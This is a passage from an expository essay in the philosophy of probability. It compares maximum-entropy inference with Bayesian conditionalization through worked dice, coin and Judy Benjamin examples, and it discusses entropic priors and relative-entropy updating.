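She can therefore reason as if the die had some fixed bias $q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ and she had a prior $p(q)$ over the possible biases. The theorem doesn't determine the prior, but a flat one, which gives every bias equal density, is a natural first try for someone who knows nothing about the die.

Neapolitan and Jiang work through a case of this kind. A friend tosses a three-sided die from a novelty shop many times and reports only that the average was 2. The biases that fit the report are $(t,\ 1-2t,\ t)$, with *t* between 0 and 1/2. If all of these are equally probable, *t* averages 1/4, so the next toss has probabilities (.25, .5, .25). MaxEnt gives 1/3 to each face. For an even number *N* of tosses, their formula with a flat prior gives face 2 the probability

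$$\frac{1 + N/2}{3 + N},$$

which is .4 after two tosses, about .46 after ten, and approaches .5. They find the answer intuitively appealing because the probability of face 2 could be as high as 1, while the other two can't exceed 1/2.

The same methods give different answers when the average is 2.5:

| Method | Question | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt with the constraint rule | next toss | .116 | .268 | .616 |
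| All sequences equally probable | one of the four tosses | .100 | .300 | .600 |
| All sequences equally probable | next toss after four | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| Flat prior over biases | next toss after four | .214 | .286 | .500 |
| Flat prior over biases | next toss after a very long run | .125 | .250 | .625 |

A coherent person with the flat prior also avoids the trouble with face 2. She first gives face 2 a probability of 1/3. A long-run average near 1 or 3 lowers it almost to zero, and an average of 2 raises it to 1/2. The possible increases and decreases balance in expectation, so she can't predict whether the report will raise or lower her probability. Under MaxEnt, a report that the average is 2 leaves her probabilities unchanged, even though it rules out most of the biases she had considered possible.

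Uffink made similar calculations for the six-sided die, and van Enk gives the values for very long runs. When the average is 4.5, the flat prior leads to probabilities of .262 for a five and .342 for a six, while MaxEnt gives .240 and .347. When the average is 3.5, the flat prior leads to .193 each for a three and a four and .141 each for a one and a six, while MaxEnt gives 1/6 for every face.

Van Enk thinks it futile to argue about whether a six should have probability .347 or .342, because the standard deviation of the die's bias towards sixes is still about .20. That seems fair for those two numbers, but the argument is harder to make for .5 and .333. The standard deviation also matters for bets on more than one toss. The probability of two sixes in a row is the square of .342 plus the square of the standard deviation, or about .155, whereas squaring .342 alone gives .117. MaxEnt for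 a single toss doesn't provide the extra term, and Jaynes accepted in 1978 that his solution could not be used to draw conclusions about frequencies.

A flat prior isn't compulsory, but according to Seidenfeld's Result 3 in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, no other exchangeable model gives MaxEnt's answers for the next toss either. The three-sided die shows why, if we require the model to agree with MaxEnt after *N* tosses whatever their average.

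Suppose all *N* tosses are 3s. The average is 3, and the only distribution with that expected score makes another 3 certain. A run of *N* 3s followed by some other face must therefore have probability zero. But any bias that gives face 3 a probability strictly between 0 and 1 would give such a run positive probability, so the prior can contain only dice that always show a 3 and dice that never do. The same argument applies to face 1. That leaves only dice that show the same face every time. If 2s are possible, *N* of them in a row make another 2 certain, but MaxEnt gives another 2 a probability of 1/3 when the average is 2. So no exchangeable model that allows all three faces can agree with MaxEnt at every average.

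The proof relies on extreme averages, which hardly ever occur in long runs. But even without them, someone who starts with 1/3 on each face doesn't get exact agreement, because the Friedman–Shimony argument about face 2 applies to the other averages too. She can still hope for approximate agreement.

### Priors that come close to maximum entropy

Porta Mana derives MaxEnt as an approximation in two ways. One assumes that the average of *f* is all a reasoner needs from past tosses to predict the next one. Her model must then be a mixture of MaxEnt distributions with different values of λ, and after many tosses her predictions approach those of the distribution whose expected value of *f* matches the observed average. This is Caticha's situation B, in which she knows that *f* matters but doesn't know its value. This derivation doesn't require her to be nearly certain that the die is fair, though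 in general she can't start from the uniform distribution.

Porta Mana thinks the assumption is too strong. Suppose someone makes it and later learns the average squared score from the same tosses. On a three-sided die, the two averages together would reveal exactly how often each face came up, but her model would not use the second. People who use MaxEnt expect to add constraints as they learn more, so a model that makes no use of new averages describes their practice poorly.

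His preferred derivation keeps all the biases possible and gives them a prior that favours high entropy:

$$p(q) \propto e^{L H(q)} .$$

Carlos Rodríguez and John Skilling had used priors of this kind, called entropic priors. The number *L* determines how strongly the prior favours a fair die, and at *L* = 0 the prior is flat. A very long run with average *r* rules out every bias whose expected score isn't *r*. The prior then determines the relative probabilities of those that remain, and if *L* is large, nearly all the probability goes to the one with the greatest entropy, which is the MaxEnt distribution.

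For this to work, *N* has to be much larger than *L*. If *L* is much larger than *N*, the prior overwhelms the data and the next toss stays at about 1/3 for each face. Even when *N* is large enough, a large *L* is a strong opinion, as the three-sided die shows:

| *L* | Face 2 after a long-run average of 2 | Earlier probability of a long-run average of 2.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .500 | 12.5 percent |
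| 10 | .351 | about 2 percent |
| 50 | .337 | about 3 in a million |
| MaxEnt (limit of large *L*) | .333 | 0 |

For her answers to come close to MaxEnt's, she must be nearly certain beforehand that the die is fair. The Friedman–Shimony theorem implies the same for anyone who starts with 1/3 on each face and plans to respond as MaxEnt does. If the average then comes out at 2.5, she adopts MaxEnt's probabilities, but she had considered that result almost impossible.

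Neapolitan and Jiang end up with something similar. They think MaxEnt is reasonable for a die from a shop known to sell fair gambling equipment, and the flat prior more reasonable for the one from the novelty shop. Their suggested prior for a reputable die treats the owner's experience as equivalent to having seen each face 50 times. After a long-run average of 2, that prior gives face 2 a probability of about .336, almost the same as MaxEnt. (They state the limit of .5 for priors of this type generally, but it assumes that all the combinations of face counts with the right average are equally probable, and within this family only the flat prior makes them so.)

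But even a very strong belief that the die is fair doesn't always lead to MaxEnt. Priors like the 50-50-50 one favour biases with a large product of the three probabilities, rather than those with high entropy. If she makes such a prior ever stronger, but the tosses still overwhelm it and average 2.5, her probabilities approach (.137, .226, .637) instead of MaxEnt's (.116, .268, .616). To get MaxEnt's probabilities, she must also think that biases with equal entropy are equally probable. It is hard to see why someone who suspected that a real die had a displaced centre of mass would think that. Porta Mana concludes that MaxEnt is only what certain priors give in the limit, not a principle, and he notes that the information-theoretic arguments for entropic priors don't determine *L*.

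## Does deriving Bayes' rule from relative entropy end the conflict?

Skyrms and Porta Mana tried to derive maximum entropy from conditionalization, using long sequences of tosses or a suitable prior. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, instead derived conditionalization from relative entropy. If Bayes' rule is just relative-entropy updating (ME) applied to data, it seems the two rules can't conflict. They concluded that the methods are "completely compatible", and credited the result to P. M. Williams, who published it in a philosophy journal in 1980.

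### The derivation

Caticha and Giffin begin by separating Bayes' theorem from Bayes' rule. Write θ for the unknown thing a person cares about and *x* for the data. The theorem relates her old probabilities to each other:

$$P_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,P_{\text{old}}(x \mid \theta)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Bayes' theorem holds whatever the data turn out to be, and it doesn't involve updating any probabilities. Bayes' rule adds that once a person observes the value *X*, her new probability for θ should be $P_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid X)$. The derivation from relative entropy yields this rule, which is also called conditionalization.

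Suppose she draws one of two coins at random. The first lands heads with probability .5 and the second with probability .8. θ is the coin she drew and *x* is the result of tossing it, so her old joint distribution covers four combinations of coin and result.

| | Before the toss | Heads for certain | Heads with 90 percent certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin, heads | .250 | .385 | .346 |
| First coin, tails | .250 | 0 | .071 |
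| Second coin, heads | .400 | .615 | .554 |
| Second coin, tails | .100 | 0 | .029 |
| First coin in total | .500 | .385 | .418 |

The next step turns the observation into a constraint. If she sees heads, the new joint distribution must give heads probability 1 and tails probability 0. There is one such condition for each possible value of *x*, and each gets its own multiplier λ(*x*). The joint distribution closest to the old one in relative entropy is then

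$$P_{\text{new}}(x, \theta) = c(x)\,P_{\text{old}}(x, \theta), \qquad c(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)}}{Z}.$$

The factor *c*(*x*) depends on *x* but not on θ, so both "heads" rows are multiplied by the same number, and the probability of each coin given heads does not change. The old probability of heads was .65, so the constraint makes the factor 1/.65 for heads and 0 for tails. Summing over *x* gives $P_{\text{new}}(\theta) = P_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid X)$, which is 5/13 for the first coin and 8/13 for the second.

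The same steps work if she glimpses the coin in bad light and is only 90 percent sure of heads. The constraint now sets the probability of heads to .9, and the first coin's probability becomes .9 × 5/13 + .1 × 5/7, or about .418. This update follows Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that makes nothing certain.

To see why relative entropy leaves the conditional probabilities alone, split it into two parts:

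$$D(P, P_{\text{old}}) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)} + \sum_x P(x)\, D\big(P(\theta \mid x),\, P_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid x)\big).$$

The constraint fixes the first part. The second part is never negative, and she can make it zero by keeping her old conditional probabilities.

The data alone don't require her to keep her old conditional probabilities. Caticha points out in a later tutorial that any probabilities for θ given the observed value would satisfy the constraint. The others are excluded by a principle of minimal updating, which requires her to revise her beliefs only as far as the new information demands. One of the axioms behind ME already requires her to keep the conditional probabilities within any domain that the new information doesn't concern, and Bayes' rule follows from that with little further argument. The derivation is therefore better evidence that the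 two rules agree about data than that conditionalization needed ME's support. Caticha and Giffin don't claim much more. They call this part of their paper mostly pedagogical and say that Bayes' rule is so compelling that a further justification may seem unnecessary.

A qualification applies when *x* is continuous, because the observed value had probability zero beforehand and the ratio that defines a conditional probability becomes 0/0. Different ways of approaching such an event as a limit can give different answers, a difficulty known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Trésor and Lukashchuk use MaxEnt to resolve the paradox, and say that Bayes' rule is a special case of MaxEnt where conditioning is unambiguous.

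### Data and expected values

The constraint in the derivation fixes the whole distribution of *x*, and the Friedman–Shimony problem doesn't arise for constraints of that kind. Before the toss, the woman with the coins may have no idea how good the light will be. She may end up 90 percent sure of heads, or 30 percent, or completely certain. As long as her possible new probabilities for heads average .65, those for the first coin average .5, which is where she started, so she doesn't have to be certain of anything beforehand.

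An expected value usually fixes much less. With three or more scores, many distributions have the same expected score, and ME selects one of them. The derivation doesn't show whether that selection matches any update a Bayesian could have planned, so it doesn't settle the disputed cases.

The derivation even counts against one common use of MaxEnt, which is to set the expected score equal to an observed average. "Four tosses averaged 2.5" is data. If *x* is the list of tosses and θ the bias of a three-sided die, ME excludes the lists with a different average and keeps the conditional probabilities on the rest. With a flat prior, that gives face 2 the earlier figure of .286 on the next toss, not MaxEnt's .268. Since ME applied to the data already gives a different distribution, someone who wants to set the expected score equal to 2.5 after four tosses needs another reason for doing so.

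### Why relative entropy in particular?

Many other measures of the distance between distributions also give Bayes' rule, so deriving the rule doesn't single out relative entropy. In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed that Jeffrey's rule minimizes several of these measures. If the constraint fixes the distribution of *x*, they are smallest when the probabilities of all outcomes with the same *x* change in the same proportion.

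Caticha and Giffin have a separate argument for that. They require that when two systems are known to be independent, it should make no difference whether one treats them separately or together. Karbelkar in 1986 and Uffink in 1995 had objected that a requirement like this leaves a whole family of entropies, one for each value of a number η:

$$S_\eta = \frac{1}{\eta(\eta+1)}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^{\,\eta+1} q_i^{-\eta}\Big).$$

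As η approaches 0, this becomes relative entropy with the sign reversed. Caticha and Giffin accept that the requirement still allows this family when applied to identical systems. They then consider a system on Earth and another in a distant galaxy. If the two needed different values of η, no single value would work for them together, so η must be the same everywhere. They take its value from physics. Jaynes had recovered statistical mechanics with η = 0, and they call it an experimental fact "without any known exceptions" that this value works for systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

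The choice of η matters when the new information is an expected value. Setting η = 1 means minimizing the sum of $p_i^2/q_i$, which agrees with Bayes' rule about the coins. But if someone with 1/3 on each face of a three-sided die learns that the expected score is 2.5, this method gives her (.083, .333, .583), whereas ME gives (.116, .268, .616). With η = 1, the probability of face 2 stays at 1/3 for every expected score between 4/3 and 8/3 and falls only outside that range. She could therefore be quite unsure about the expected score within that range and still be coherent, provided the values she considers possible average 2.

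The choice of η = 0 is therefore partly responsible for the conflict, and experimental physics is an odd basis for defending it. We know that energy is the relevant quantity for a gas in equilibrium, but MaxEnt's success there doesn't show how somebody should respond to the news that a die has an expected score of 2.5. Caticha's later version doesn't appeal to thermodynamics. It applies the independence requirement to any number of systems, even infinitely many, and he says this leaves only relative entropy. That argument is cleaner, but it doesn't address whether a person's future probabilities average out to her present ones.

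Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, generalize entropy in another way, by letting it depend on what a decision maker stands to lose. They warn that the incompatibility with Bayesian updating carries over, and quote a referee's remark that they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality". Their account also suggests why the incompatibility persists. Suppose a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she knows only the constraint, the MaxEnt distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. But if she guards against the worst case after each piece of news, there is no obvious reason why the probabilities she might end up with should average out to the ones she held before, as they do under Bayesian updating.

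### What relative entropy repairs

ME does answer one old objection to MaxEnt, that its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, MaxEnt gives a die's landing on six probability 1/2 if the outcomes are "six" and "not six", but 1/6 if they are the six faces. Seidenfeld's Result 2 uses two descriptions of a roll, one with six outcomes and one with fourteen. They conflict because fourteen equally probable outcomes can't be divided evenly among six faces.

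With relative entropy, she can start from a distribution *q* that gives each face 1/6 under either description. Updating on a constraint on the score then multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes belonging to a face by the same factor, so each face's final probability doesn't depend on how finely she described the roll. But ME is a rule for changing *q* and, unlike MaxEnt, isn't meant to supply her first probabilities, so she has to get *q* some other way.

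Seidenfeld's Result 4 shows that the Friedman–Shimony problem remains after the change. In the example of two fair dice, the expected total is 7, and the probability of a total of 7 is 1/6, or .167. If an agent learns that the expected total is 8 or that it is 6, ME lowers this probability to .153. Any other expected total except 7 also lowers it, so she can plan to reach these answers by conditioning only if she is certain that the expected total will be 7. The proof applies Shimony's argument to the ratio of each new probability to the old one.

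Yu (2025) defends Skyrms's use of long sequences of tosses against this objection. He argues that the Friedman–Shimony result is either harmless or a problem for every method of enlarging the space of possibilities. It may be harmless because probability 1 isn't the same as logical certainty in an infinite space. Almost all infinite sequences of tosses of a fair die average 3.5, but a sequence that averages 5 is still possible, and someone who learned that the average was 5 could revise her beliefs. This is true, but before learning it she would bet any sum to win a penny that the average will be within 0.01 of 3.5.

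Yu also argues that any plan for responding to evidence restricts what one can expect the evidence to be. For example, a rule could put all the probability on the two whole scores on either side of the expected score. Someone who starts with 1/6 on each face can reach that rule's answers by conditioning only if she gives a probability of about 43 percent to an expected score of 2 or less. Yu sees no difference in kind between this and the concentration at 3.5. But he also describes a larger space in which every distribution over the six faces is equally probable. Each face still starts at 1/6 there, while the expected score has a standard deviation of about .65 around 3.5. A person can start in that state and condition without difficulty, although she won't get MaxEnt's answers. Every enlarged space implies something about future evidence, as Yu says, but some of these implications are much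 easier to believe than others.

### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known version of the problem in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost on a military exercise. She gives probability .5 to being in Blue territory and .5 to being in Red territory, with .25 for each of Red's two parts, a headquarters area and a second company's area. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area.

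The message seems to be only about where she is if she is in Red territory, but ME raises her probability for Blue from .5 to .533. ME would have raised it by the same amount if the message had given odds of 1 to 3. Any odds except even ones would raise it, so she can foresee that news about Red will make her more confident of Blue. Like the owner of the three-sided die, she will lose money if she trades at her own prices. She will lose about 3 cents on a one-dollar ticket, whichever of the two messages she hears.

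One argument for .533 is that Blue's probability rises smoothly as the odds grow, to .591 at 9 to 1 and .654 at 99 to 1. In the limit she knows that she isn't in the second company's area, and conditioning on that gives Blue 2/3. If she kept Blue at .5 for all finite odds, her probability would have to jump to 2/3 in the limit.

However, whether Blue should rise to 2/3 depends on how headquarters chose its message. Suppose headquarters was always going to name one Red area where Judy isn't, choosing at random if she is in Blue. She could then expect a message of this kind, and conditioning on having received it leaves Blue at .5. (The Monty Hall problem has the same structure.) If she conditions only on what the message says and ignores how headquarters chose it, Blue predictably rises to 2/3. A hasty use of conditionalization therefore raises Judy's puzzle too, but that doesn't vindicate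 either ME or the hasty use.

Another defence relies on counting possibilities. We can divide the map into small patches of equal area and count the collections of patches in which the Red headquarters area has three times as many as the second company's area. As the patches shrink, Blue's share in almost all of these collections approaches .551. This gives some support for raising Blue's probability, but not for ME's exact figure of .533. Counting long sequences of random drops onto the map does lead to that figure. Four drops in Red can split evenly between its two areas in six orders, but they can split 3 to 1 in favour of headquarters in only four. Requiring 3 to 1 odds therefore eliminates a larger share of the sequences with many drops in Red than of those with few.

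Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, offers a different reason for accepting the result. On his account, Judy is being charitable to her informant by assuming that the report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. This explains the result well once she has the message, but it helps less beforehand, because if she knows that a complete report on the odds within Red is coming, she can allow for that before she turns on the radio.

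### Which constraints stay in force?

Conflicts also arise over the order in which a person imposes constraints. Suppose she learns that a die's expected score is 3.5, and then that the face is odd. Imposing both constraints together gives a five a probability of .466, while letting "odd" replace the earlier constraint gives 1/3. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, argue that the two results answer different problems. She should update in sequence, enforcing only the new constraint, if the new information makes the old one obsolete, and enforce both at once if the old one is still valid. This choice doesn't arise for observations from several experiments, because a later experiment can't undo an earlier one, and the order makes no difference.

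Their example is a factory that makes loaded dice. The dice vary, but on average a two is twice as probable as a five. A customer who buys one die and tosses it should update in sequence, since the tosses are about her die and the average is about the factory. A quality control engineer who tosses randomly chosen dice wants to know about the factory's whole output, so for him the average remains in force. In both cases the answer has the form

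$$P_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,P_{\text{old}}(X \mid \theta)\,e^{\beta f(\theta)},$$

which is Bayes' rule with an extra factor. The customer sets β before she looks at the data. The engineer sets it afterwards, so that his final distribution still satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a factory produces both kinds of coin in equal numbers, so the average chance of heads is .65. A customer's coin lands heads, and she now gives probability 5/13 to its being the first kind, which raises her expected chance of heads to .685. If she had to keep the average at .65, she would have to return to 1/2 for each kind and would have learned nothing from the toss. That is the right result for an engineer who already knows the factory's proportions, because one toss of a random coin shouldn't change them.

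Bayes' rule can probably handle the engineer's problem, although Giffin and Caticha say it can't. The engineer could assign probabilities to the different mixtures of dice that the factory might be producing, including only those that satisfy the constraint. Conditioning on the tosses would change these probabilities but couldn't violate the constraint, because any average of mixtures that satisfy it also satisfies it. So conditioning preserves the constraint if it is a known fact about the factory, and lets the data override it if it is only the customer's earlier expectation about her own die. With ME, the customer has to decide separately which of these she is dealing with, since the formula can be applied to either.

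Williamson would settle the conflict in favour of entropy. He thinks a person who gets new evidence should maximize entropy afresh, subject to all her current evidence, even if the result differs from what conditionalization gives. The order in which she learned things then no longer matters, but she still has to decide whether an expected score of 3.5 is part of her evidence once she knows that the face is odd. She must also be willing to set Judy's probability for Blue at a half even though she knows that learning odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3 will raise it.
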